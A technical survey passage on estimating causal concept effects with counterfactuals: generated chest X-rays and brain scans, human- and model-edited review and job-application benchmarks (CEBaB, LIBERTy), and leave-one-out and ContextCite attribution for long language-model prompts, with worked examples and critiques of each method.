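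Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the measure for this. For an attribute C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

effect of C = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

where f is the classifier's output. This is an average causal effect, with a meaningful attribute in place of a pixel. The same difference for a single image is an individual causal effect. The definition assumes that someone can change one attribute and leave the others alone, which is impossible if two attributes exclude each other.

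The method needs few forward passes through the classifier. For 1,000 scans and four attributes, the analyst runs the classifier on 1,000 redrawn originals and 4,000 altered scans, which takes five seconds at 1,000 passes a second. Most of the work is in training the generator, which needs thousands of images labeled for every attribute.

### Tests on scenes and faces

Goyal and colleagues pasted the same object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and place. They could add or remove the object exactly, so they knew its true effect on a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of room. They varied how often the object appeared in each kind of room.

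Their generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it from the code and some labels. They used it in two ways. The first draws two pictures from the same random code, one with the object and one without. The second encodes a real picture, redraws it with the object's label reversed and compares the result with the original. The last column shows the simple difference in average score between pictures with and without the object:

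| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Two generated pictures | Real and generated picture | Simple difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |

The simple difference is always too high because pictures with the object more often show bathrooms. Comparing two generated pictures came close to the true effect, while comparing a real picture with a generated one missed about half of it in three of the four cases, possibly because a redrawn picture differs from a photograph in other ways that also affect the classifier. Redrawing the original as well, with its labels unchanged, should cancel some of this error.

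For faces, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women and measured the effect of blonde hair on its output. They had no true pairs of photographs, so they used estimates from a second generator, StarGAN, as the reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the StarGAN estimate was 0.523. Their own generator gave 0.585 when they compared two generated faces and 0.513 when they compared a real face with a generated one. The simple difference was 0.752.

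The close match between 0.513 and 0.523 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goyal and colleagues calculated the StarGAN figure by comparing real faces with generated ones. That procedure did badly on the scenes, so both figures could be wrong in the same way.

They also suggest two quick tests for when the true effects are unknown. The class should have a large effect on the classifier, and a random label unrelated to the image should have none. On coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they could still be wrong after passing both.

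### Redrawing a chest X-ray

Suppose an X-ray shows a 60-year-old woman without a pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). To find out how the same scan would look with an effusion, the analyst follows three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

The generator treats a scan as a function of the patient's attributes and a remainder u, which covers everything the attributes leave unexplained, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The analyst first runs the generator backwards on the scan to infer u. She then changes the effusion label from absent to present and runs the generator forwards with the new label and the same u.

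*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents a generator that stores most of u in a layered code and the rest as noise in each pixel. Suppose a pixel at the base of the lung has a brightness of 70, and the generator predicts a mean of 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The pixel is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the generator predicts a mean of 180 with the same standard deviation when there is an effusion, the pixel's new brightness is 180 + 2 × 5 = 190.

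Changing one attribute may also change others, depending on the causal graph. In the 2023 chest model, age affects the disease, so making the woman 80 could also give her an effusion. An analyst interested only in the direct effect of age would keep the disease fixed. In one of the brain scans, changing a 56-year-old woman's sex to male raised her brain volume from 1,233 to 1,366 ml and the volume of her ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, from 18.7 to 21.7 ml. The generator then redrew the scan to match these volumes.

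### Building the generators

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained the brain generator on 19,466 scans from the UK Biobank and the chest generator on X-rays of 62,336 patients from the MIMIC-CXR collection. Both generators worked at 192 by 192 pixels and had about 17 million parameters. Each brain scan was a single slice labelled with age, sex, scan type and the two volumes. The X-rays were labelled with age, sex, race and effusion.

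Training on the brain scans took about 650,000 steps of 32 images each, so the network processed each scan over a thousand times. Training on the chest images took 210,000 steps, and the network processed images from each patient roughly a hundred times.

At first, the generators often produced images that did not reflect the changed label. The researchers therefore trained separate networks to predict the attributes from a scan, and fine-tuned each generator until these predictors detected the new values. For effusion, the predictor's score rose from 0.724 to 0.982, where guessing scores 0.5. But the researchers used the same predictors to fine-tune the generators and to measure the result, so part of the improvement may come from changes that raise the score without looking like fluid.

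*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) replaced the autoencoder with a flow, a network that turns noise into an image in small steps and can run those steps backwards to recover u. The paper used MIMIC-CXR at the same image size and needed no fine-tuning. Changing the disease with the 2023 generator lowered a predictor's score for race by 16 points compared with real scans, whereas with the flow the score differed by 0.6 points.

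Few hospitals have enough labelled scans to train such a network from scratch. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called RadCF on one collection, CheXpert, and adapted it to another, NIH-14. Adapting it meant training 24 million parameters in the flow and 84 million in an autoencoder, whereas training from scratch involved 766 million. With only 5% of NIH-14, the adapted generator changed the direction of the X-ray beam in 99.3% of scans, compared with 68.4% for a generator trained from scratch on the same 5%.

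Three-dimensional scans are harder. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) notes that an earlier high-fidelity model used only two-dimensional slices and clearly visible signs of ageing. The paper aims at the subtler changes that matter in psychiatry. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) compares six generators that were adapted to whole brains and take the volumes of brain regions as inputs. It concludes that new designs need to capture better how those regions depend on one another.

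### Checks that need no true counterfactual

Nobody can X-ray the same woman at the same moment with and without an effusion. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, therefore test properties that hold in every causal model. Write g(x, a, b) for scan x, with attributes a, redrawn with attributes b:

| Check | What the analyst compares | Perfect result |
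|---|---|---|
| Composition | x with g(x, a, a), where no attribute changes | No difference |
| Reversibility | x with g(g(x, a, b), b, a), where the attributes change and change back | No difference |
| Effectiveness | b with the attributes a predictor reads from g(x, a, b) | The predictor reads b |

Reversibility applies only if each altered image corresponds to exactly one original, which is hard to establish for real scans.

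Monteiro and colleagues showed on coloured digits that all three checks are necessary. A generator that always returned the original image had no composition or reversibility error, but its digit matched the requested one only 10.5% of the time. A second generator, which drew a new digit from the labels without using the original, matched 97.1% of the time but had an error of 19.0 on the other two checks. An ordinary autoencoder matched 98.7% of the time, with a composition error of 6.0 and a reversibility error of 7.7. After ten redrawings with no change of label, its composition error rose to 17.4, so hardly anything of the original was left.

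On photographs of faces, the same team found a trade-off between composition error and effectiveness. When their generator kept the whole code of the original face, its composition error was 3.7 and its effectiveness score for smiling was 0.85 out of 1. When it kept only 8 of the 42 parts of the code, effectiveness rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) adds two more checks: whether the images look realistic, and whether they change no more than necessary.

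Xing and colleagues compared four generators on chest X-rays. These are the results when they changed the effusion, with a predictor judging the effusion and the sex. The diffusion model follows a design from *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025):

| Generator | Effusion changed | Sex preserved | Composition error | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% | 0.045 | 0.246 |
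| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| 2025 flow | 49.7% | 97.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| RadCF | 65.9% | 96.8% | 0.017 | 0.039 |

None of these would give a reliable causal concept effect for effusion. If RadCF adds or removes the fluid in two thirds of the scans and leaves the rest unchanged, the average effect will be about a third too small. The autoencoder nearly always changes the effusion, but it also seems to change the patient's sex in up to a quarter of the scans. If the classifier responds to sex, some of that response will be counted as an effect of effusion. These percentages are approximate because the predictors make mistakes.

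### Passing every check with the wrong answer

Even perfect scores would not be enough. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2025 that the checks are not evidence of causal validity, and they give a simple example of two models that fit the same data but disagree about individuals. To apply it to X-rays, suppose a scan is a single number x, the brightness at the base of the lung, and u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

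| | Without effusion | With effusion | Healthy scan of 0.8, redrawn with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | x = u | x = 1 + u | 1.8 |
| Generator B | x = u | x = 2 − u | 1.2 |

Both generators produce healthy scans spread evenly from 0 to 1 and scans with effusion spread evenly from 1 to 2, so no amount of data can distinguish the generators. Both return the original 0.8 when nothing changes and when the effusion is added and then removed. A predictor recognises the effusion each time because the new value is above 1. Both generators therefore pass all three checks perfectly.

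If a classifier's output is x/2, the effusion raises it by 0.5 for this patient with generator A and by 0.2 with generator B. At least one of these individual effects must be wrong. The causal concept effect, which is the average over all patients, is 0.5 with both generators.

*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observational data almost never determine a unique counterfactual for an image. The 2025 flow gets a unique answer by assuming that patients keep their order, so the brightest healthy lung would also be the brightest with an effusion. This assumption rules out B. In a test on points from ellipses, where the true answers were known, the flow's average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method. But the ellipses satisfied the assumption, and X-rays of different patients cannot show whether effusions do too.

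### When the hospital's marks change with the disease

Correlated attributes can also make the average effect wrong. Suppose one hospital treats most patients with effusions and prints a letter in the corner of every scan. The letter appears on 90% of scans with an effusion and 10% of scans without one. The generator has a label for effusion but none for the hospital.

Such a generator could learn to switch the letter whenever it switches the effusion. When it adds fluid to a healthy scan, it also adds the letter if the letter is missing and removes the letter if it is there. The altered scans then have the letter 90% of the time, like real scans with effusions. The generator passes all three checks because it leaves the letter alone when no label changes, switches it back when the effusion label changes back, and draws the fluid correctly.

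Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to its score for fluid and 0.5 for the letter. The true effect of the fluid is 0.3, but the estimate using the generator is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, because the share of scans with the letter rises by 80 percentage points. The simple difference in average score between scans with and without effusions is also 0.7, so the generator has not improved the estimate. If the classifier ignored the fluid, the estimated effect would still be 0.4, and the analyst might conclude that the classifier had learned to recognise the disease.

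Monteiro and colleagues measured a similar error by giving each digit its own typical colour. Changing the digit should not change the colour. When an autoencoder changed the digit, its colour error was 1.3 percentage points if digits and colours were unrelated in training, and 10.7 if each digit appeared only in its own range of colours. Resampling the training images to make the colours more balanced reduced the error only to 6.4, because some combinations of digit and colour never occurred. When 1% of the images had random colours, resampling reduced the error from 8.5 to 2.3.

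A few exceptions can therefore help a great deal, but only if someone has labelled them. In the hospital example, the analyst would need to record which scans carry the letter, resample so that the letter is equally common in scans with and without effusions, and give the generator a separate label for it. This does not help with unrecorded causes. The 2023 and 2026 chest generators both assume there are none, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably violate this assumption.

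The predictors can learn the same false association. If a predictor treats the letter as a sign of effusion, a generator could pass the effectiveness check by drawing the letter without any fluid. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) adds a black dot to the centre of 90% of the X-rays of sick patients, which makes it easy to see whether the generator changes the dot along with the disease.

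A generator can help expose a classifier that relies on a suspicious attribute, if that attribute has a label. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, using data in which the X-ray view was increasingly correlated with the disease. This correlation occurs in hospitals because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken lying down. Changing only the view altered the diagnosis in 11% of scans for the classifier trained without the correlation and 47% for the one trained with the strongest correlation. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this reliance on the view.

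The rise is good evidence that the biased classifiers used the view. The 11% is harder to interpret. In the comparison of generators, a predictor's output matched the original effusion status in only 73% of scans after RadCF changed the view, so some of the diagnoses may have changed because RadCF accidentally altered the fluid too.

For a few attributes, real pairs of images exist. Some UK Biobank participants had two types of brain scan, which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues show side by side in their 2023 paper. An analyst could use the generator to convert one type to the other, then compare the classifier's outputs on the generated scan and the real one. For effusions, she could use X-rays taken before and after doctors drained the fluid. The patient's position would differ slightly, but the hospital's letter would be the same in both X-rays, so it would be easy to tell if the generator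 had removed the letter along with the fluid.

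## Documents with one stated fact changed

People can edit a document far more easily than a chest X-ray. If a restaurant review complains about a rude waiter, an editor can make the waiter friendly and leave everything else unchanged. An analyst then runs a classifier on both versions, and the change in its output is the causal concept effect of service for that review. The edited review may be the wrong comparison, though, because a diner who had actually met a friendly waiter might have written a shorter review or complained less about the food.

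For the *CEBaB* benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit real reviews so that one stated fact changed. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used equations to set the facts in each document and had a language model write the text. Changing one fact could change others through the equations before the model wrote the new version. Different explanation methods work best on the two benchmarks.

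### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham and colleagues collected edited versions of 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable. A review could be positive or negative about each of four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), or not mention it. Each edit aimed to change one concept, for example by making the food bad or removing any mention of noise. The originals and edits totalled 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. According to the majority of labellers, 99% of the edits achieved their goal.

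The ratings show how much each concept matters to readers, and the same pairs of reviews show how much it matters to a classifier. This table gives the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive, for human raters and for BERT, a small language model trained to predict the rating:

| Concept | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
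| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service and ambiance affect BERT's ratings more than people's. A faithful attribution should therefore assign service an effect of 1.42 stars, even though its effect on readers' ratings is only about one star.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could estimate how an edit to a review would change the classifier's output, using the original review but not the edited version. They compared six published methods with simple matching. If a review praises the food and complains about the waiter, matching finds another review that praises both and has the same labels for ambiance and noise. The estimated effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

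Matching did best overall, and only two of the six methods equalled it on any of the three measures of error. The comparison was uneven because matching used both the concept's new value and predicted labels for all four concepts, while four of the other methods used neither. Still, people were already using those methods to explain classifiers, and they did worse overall than matching, which is a low standard because it works by looking up a similar review.

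### Edits by a language model

A language model can also write the edited review. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept and keep the others fixed. They compared these edits with several kinds of matching on CEBaB. The table gives the average error over five classifiers and 24 concept changes. The error is the average of three distances between the estimated and reference effects, which measure their difference in direction, in size, and overall.

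| Source of the comparison text | One text | Average of ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by a network trained to recognise good matches | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by a network trained to predict stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
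| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The edits clearly outperformed matching, although matching was up to a thousand times faster. Matching did worse mainly because the pool of reviews lacked good candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, their own matching network usually found them, and its error fell to 0.09.

They also proposed a minimum standard called order-faithfulness. A method meets it if, whenever it ranks one concept change above another, the first really has the larger average effect. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard if the approximations give the right prediction on average, while a hidden common cause can make any method that uses only observed data fail it. Whether a language model's edits satisfy that condition has to be tested empirically, and LIBERTy reports much less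 favourable results than CEBaB.

### One job application, step by step

LIBERTy contains job applications, interviews with nurses and posts to a medical forum. One of the published applications comes from a 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high-school education, nine years of experience and low socioeconomic status.

Each fact is a number in the causal model. Education, for example, runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. Gender, race and age are drawn at random, and each later fact depends on earlier ones plus noise, rounded to the nearest allowed value. For this applicant, the codes for gender (G) and race (R) are 0 and the code for age (A) is 1. Suppose the noise terms are those in the table, and the analyst changes her education to a master's degree:

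| Fact | Equation before rounding | Noise | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (E) | 0.4(R + A + G) + noise | −0.1 | 0.3, high school | Set to 2, master's |
| Experience (W) | 0.5A + 0.3E + noise | 0.2 | 0.7, 6–10 years | 1.3, 6–10 years |
| Status (S) | 0.45E + 0.25A + noise | 0.1 | 0.35, low | 1.25, medium |
| Volunteering (V) | 0.2E + 0.3S + noise | −0.3 | −0.3, none | 0.4, none |
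| Certificates (C) | 0.15(E + W) + noise | 0.1 | 0.25, none | 0.55, some |
| Hiring label | 0.3(E + V + C + W) + noise | 0 | 0.3, not recommended | 1.2, potential hire |

The degree also raises her status and gives her a certificate. Her gender, race, age and all the noise terms stay the same. These are Pearl's steps for counterfactuals, except that the analyst has already recorded the noise, which she would have to infer for an X-ray.

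The language model GPT-4o then writes the application from the list of facts, a persona and a template. The persona supplies personal details, such as the time this applicant interrupted a family dinner to explain a new way of testing adverts. The template supplies the structure of a real personal statement. For the changed version, GPT-4o gets the new facts with the same persona and template. It always chooses the most likely next word, so the wording isn't random.

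Finally, the analyst runs the classifier on both applications. If the probability of "potential hire" rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reference effect of the degree on that output is +0.2. This is a total effect, because it includes the effects of the higher status and the certificate. CEBaB's editors kept the other concepts fixed, so its reference effects are direct.

The texts average 311 to 351 words, depending on the data set, and each data set has 932 to 1,317 pairs. Running a classifier on all 3,247 pairs takes about 6,500 forward passes, or about seven seconds at a thousand passes a second. Writing the texts takes far more computation, because a language model needs a forward pass for each word or part of a word.

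### Matching beats editing

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five classifiers. They trained three (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated documents and gave the other two (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) only instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro edited the documents, which a different model had written.

They also scored order-faithfulness as the share of comparisons in which a method puts two effects in the right order. Random guessing would get about half of them right. For example, if the reference effects on one output are +0.2 for education and +0.05 for status, a method that estimates +0.1 and +0.02 gets credit for that comparison because the order is right, even though the sizes are wrong.

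| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Ordering score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Match by a network trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted probabilities of each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a general sentence-comparison network | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by an untuned language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edit by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
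| Erasing the concept inside the network | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The erasure result covers only the medical posts and three classifiers. The eighth method, a version of Shapley values for concepts, ranks concepts only across a whole data set. It came last in that test with an ordering score of 0.41, while the edits scored 0.61 and the best kind of matching scored 0.85.

Even the best method gets about a quarter of the individual comparisons wrong. Edits did worse here than every kind of matching, although they had about half the error of matching on CEBaB.

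### Why the ranking reversed

Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models edit in much the same way, by changing as few words as possible. If so, CEBaB would reward a model for imitating a human editor. LIBERTy's references come from the process that generated the documents. Matched documents also come from that process, but the editing model has had no exposure to it.

Another benchmark gives some support to the point about imitation. Gat and colleagues built it from tweets, with reference edits written by GPT-4. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Edits therefore seem to agree with other edits, whether or not a human wrote them. But matching was at a disadvantage in this test, because it had to choose from tweets on different subjects.

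Edits did worst on the medical posts, with an error of 0.67 and an ordering score of 0.36. This result makes it harder to defend the claim that edits fail because they ignore the causal process. If that claim were right, edits should do best where changing one fact rarely affects another, as in these posts. Five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, so an editor who changes only the patient's dizziness makes the same change that the equations produce.

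Matching on concept labels also ignores the causal process. When education changes, the method searches for an application with the same status and certificates as before, although the equations may have changed both. Its error on job applications was still lower than that of the edits, at 0.46 against 0.52.

Telling the editor about the causes did not help much either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on job applications and the three trained classifiers. A prompt that named the facts to hold fixed and the facts that might change had an error of 0.57. A prompt that only asked for the change had an error of 0.59, and one that listed all the other facts without their causal roles had an error of 0.54. These results do not support the paper's claim that the prompt with causal roles was the best.

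A more likely explanation is that the reference texts differ from the originals in too many ways. In the published pair for the marketing applicant, the only fact meant to change is her socioeconomic status, from low to medium. But the new application also adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement, and a classifier may well respond to these achievements. A careful edit would leave them out and probably change the output less. A matched application is a different text altogether, so it is more likely to change the output a lot, and two of the three distances used to measure error depend on the size of the change.

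Ties may also lower the edits' ordering scores. If two edits both leave the classifier's output unchanged, the difference between their estimated effects is zero, which agrees with neither a positive nor a negative reference difference. Edits had an ordering score of 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on the medical posts, and ties seem a more likely cause than edits getting the order backwards nine times out of ten. Exact ties are rare for matching, because Toker and colleagues averaged three matches for each document. These explanations are guesses, because the published error combines the three distances and the ordering score does not count ties separately.

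The reversal is also incomplete. With GPT-4o as the classifier, edits to job applications had the lowest error of any method, 0.43, but also the lowest ordering score, 0.60. With Qwen-2.5, their error on the same applications was 0.73. Both classifiers received the same edits and reference texts, so the difference must come from how the classifiers respond to them.

Imitation also does not explain the results of matching with a network trained to predict the label. This approach did no better than random on CEBaB with one match, but came first on LIBERTy. Such a network tends to place documents with the same predicted label close together, so the nearest match should often get the same output, which would make the concept appear to have no effect. That could account for the poor result on CEBaB, but it makes the success on LIBERTy harder to explain. Part of the advantage on LIBERTy comes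 from the matching network's similarity to the model being explained. The matching network was a DeBERTa model, and its error was 0.16 when explaining another DeBERTa model but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

A direct test would be to have people edit LIBERTy's job applications and compare Gemini's edits with both the human edits and the regenerated texts. If the classifiers responded similarly to Gemini's edits and the human edits, but differently to the regenerated texts, Toker and colleagues would be right that CEBaB rewards imitation. That result would not show whether human edits or regenerated texts are the better reference.

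### Which reference to trust

The better reference depends on the question. If the marketing applicant wants to know whether adding a certificate would improve her chances, she would change only that line of her application, which is what an edit does. An auditor who wants to know how a person's gender affects the classifier's decisions may also want to count gender's effects on education or work. In one of LIBERTy's nurse interviews, changing the nurse from a man to a woman also moves her from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender affects department in the equations. The reference effect includes the classifier's response to both changes.

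CEBaB's main strength is that its original reviews are real and several people checked each edit. But the editors had not eaten the meals, so they had to imagine how a different meal would have changed the review. Their edits change the text rather than the visit that led to it. The reviews are also short and cover only four concepts, so good results on them may not carry over to medical records.

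LIBERTy's references are exact for its own generator. GPT-4o is part of the causal model, so if a change of status leads it to add a sentence about leading teams, that sentence formally counts as an effect of status, even though another writer given the same facts might not add it. Averaging over many applications should reduce the influence of such accidents, but they still affect the scores for individual documents.

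*RATE* (2024) studies reward models, which score the answers of other language models. It checks for this kind of problem by rewriting the rewritten texts, much like the reversibility check for generated scans. The same check would not help with LIBERTy's generator, because GPT-4o would get the original prompt again and write the original text. Giving GPT-4o the same facts in a different order would be more useful. Any change in the classifier's output would then come from wording alone, and an effect would have to be larger than that change to be meaningful.

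Without this comparison, small effects are hard to interpret. Toker and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity to a concept by summing the absolute changes in its output probabilities. For Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews, this sum is between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, as expected if the model responded mainly to incidental wording.

They also report that general language models respond weakly to race, gender and age, and suggest that developers trained them to do so. The evidence is mixed. On job applications, GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender was 0.208, but its sensitivity to certificates was only slightly higher, at 0.227, and developers are unlikely to have trained it to ignore qualifications. On the nurse interviews, its sensitivity to race was 0.724, the highest of the five classifiers.

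The equations are also crude. They code race as a number from 0 to 3 and add 0.4 of an education level for each step. Toker and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for testing explanations, because the classifier's response to a document is real even if the document is synthetic. This is a good defence of the reference effects, but it doesn't show that the same explanation methods would rank first on documents that people wrote.

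### What remains unknown about real documents

GPT-4o wrote LIBERTy's job applications under instructions to state every fact explicitly, including race and socioeconomic status. Real applicants rarely write that they come from a "medium socioeconomic background". A classifier might infer their background from a school, an address or a hobby, and an editor would have to find and change all of these clues. Even in LIBERTy, human annotators could find or infer only 85% of the listed facts in the job applications, compared with 98% in the nurse interviews and 100% in the medical posts.

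Matching becomes harder as the number of facts grows. The eight facts about a job applicant have 3,456 possible combinations, but the explanation methods had only 500 documents to learn from. Most applicants therefore have no exact match, in which case label matching accepts a document with one difference. A real application contains far more than eight relevant facts, many of them unlabelled.

Researchers have begun to use changed texts to test language models' explanations of their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares each concept's causal effect on a model's answers with the effect that the model's explanations imply. If the explanations often cite a candidate's experience, but changing that experience hardly changes the answers, the explanations are unfaithful. The method doesn't need equations describing how the questions were generated, but its results depend on how well the altered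 questions change only the intended concept.

A later study from the group behind LIBERTy suggests that generated documents may hide differences between models. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to list the concepts that distinguish the classes in a task. Each model then rewrote the texts, changing one concept at a time. The researchers kept a rewrite if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. They used the results to draw a causal graph of how the concepts lead to each model's prediction.

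The method takes a lot of computation. Each chain has 11 steps and tries every concept at each step, so ten concepts can produce 110 accepted rewrites per document. Each failed rewrite can take up to five more attempts. The model being explained also checks its own rewrites, so its errors about a concept could go undetected. There is no known graph to compare the results with.

The three models used similar concepts on LIBERTy's medical posts, but each relied on different concepts on natural text. If this holds generally, a method that explains several models well on generated documents might explain only some of them on real ones. But the tasks also differed, since the medical posts describe seven symptoms chosen in advance, while the film reviews in the same study can praise or criticise almost anything. LIBERTy took its medical templates from 1,310 real posts on a Reddit forum, so repeating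 the analysis on posts from that forum would help separate the effect of generated text from that of the task.

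## Long prompts given to language models

Many question-answering systems search for relevant documents and put them in a language model's prompt. The documents can run to hundreds of pages, so a user may want to know which passages led to the answer. An analyst can remove a passage and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. She doesn't need to write a replacement, unlike the editors of the restaurant reviews. As with DNA letters and pixels, she also doesn't need a causal graph.

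Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

score of i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the original answer, Q the question and C the full set of passages. If removing a passage cuts the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.045, the score is ln(0.90 / 0.045) = 3.0. Each removal takes one forward pass, because a language model can compute the probability of every word in a given answer at once.

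A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a prompt has 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens each, and the model has 70 billion parameters. One pass then takes 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about nine seconds on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second:

| What the analyst removes | Forward passes | Time at 9 seconds a pass |
|---|---|---|
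| Each sentence | 1,000 | 2.5 hours |
| Each token | 25,000 | 2.6 days |
| Each pair of sentences | 499,500 | 52 days |
| Every subset of the sentences | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹⁴ years |

Removing each sentence in turn and rerunning the model takes computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length, because a longer prompt has more sentences and each run takes longer. For a prompt of a million tokens, this would take more than five months.

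### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose a user asks when a museum opened, and passages A and B both give the year as 1962. The model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.90. If the analyst removes A, the model can still use B, so the probability stays at 0.90 and A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. Removing both cuts the probability to 0.045. The two scores wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on either passage.

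The scores can also be too high. If the question is where the museum's architect was born, passage A might name the architect and passage B the birthplace. Removing either passage or both then lowers the log-probability by 3, so the two scores add up to 6, twice the total effect.

Repeated facts are common in long documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied documents that contain text, tables and charts. For half of the questions whose answer also appeared on another page, a standard search returned both pages among its top five results. Some benchmarks underrepresent questions with repeated answers because they keep only questions for which removing one part of the page clearly makes the answer less likely. One such filter kept 68% of the questions without a copy of the fact and 37% of those with one.

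Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing the scores. This is easy for identical passages but harder when, for example, the same date appears once in a sentence and once in a table. Removing duplicates also changes the input, so the new scores don't show which copy the model used in the original prompt.

If the model also learned the museum's opening date during training, removing every passage about it from the prompt may not change the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) points out that a passage can support a statement without having caused it. A low score for that passage is then correct, but it doesn't help a user who wants a citation to check.

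A low score also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since two passages may contain the same information. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well removing passages distinguishes claims based on them from claims based on memory. Across six models, leave-one-out attribution scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5. Removing all the passages together scored 0.62 to 0.75. This solves the problem of copies in the prompt, but the model may still have the same information in memory.

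*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule for making this distinction from leave-one-out scores. The rule sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and counts a passage as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If any score is positive, the largest share is always at least 1/k, so the rule counts at least one passage as a source even if removing it barely changes the answer.

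### Thirty-two random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduced the number of passes by removing many sentences at once. Their method, ContextCite, creates random versions of the prompt, removing each sentence with probability 1/2. It runs the model on each version and records the log-odds of the original answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the log-odds based on which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its attribution.

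Ordinary regression would need at least as many passes as there are sentences. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so ContextCite uses lasso, which sets most weights to zero. If k of d sentences matter, the number of passes needed grows in proportion to k log d. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 passes were enough for 98 sentences. ContextCite can reuse those 32 passes to explain any other statement in the answer.

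In tests on news summaries and two sets of questions, with up to 1,000 examples from each, ContextCite with 32 passes matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity. It also did better than Kernel SHAP, especially with few passes.

The regression gives some credit to passages that repeat a fact. Suppose again that removing both A and B lowers the log-probability by 3. Removing A has an effect only when B is also missing, which happens in half of the random prompts, so the regression gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. (Using log-odds changes the numbers but not the pattern.) With five copies of the fact, each gets a weight of only 3/16, or about 0.19, and on average only one of the 32 random prompts lacks all five. Lasso may then set all five weights to zero.

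The results in *One Fact, Many Places* fit this calculation. When the input contained a copy of the fact, ContextCite gave the marked evidence about a third of its usual score. The evidence ranked 13.0 on average, compared with 2.7 without a copy.

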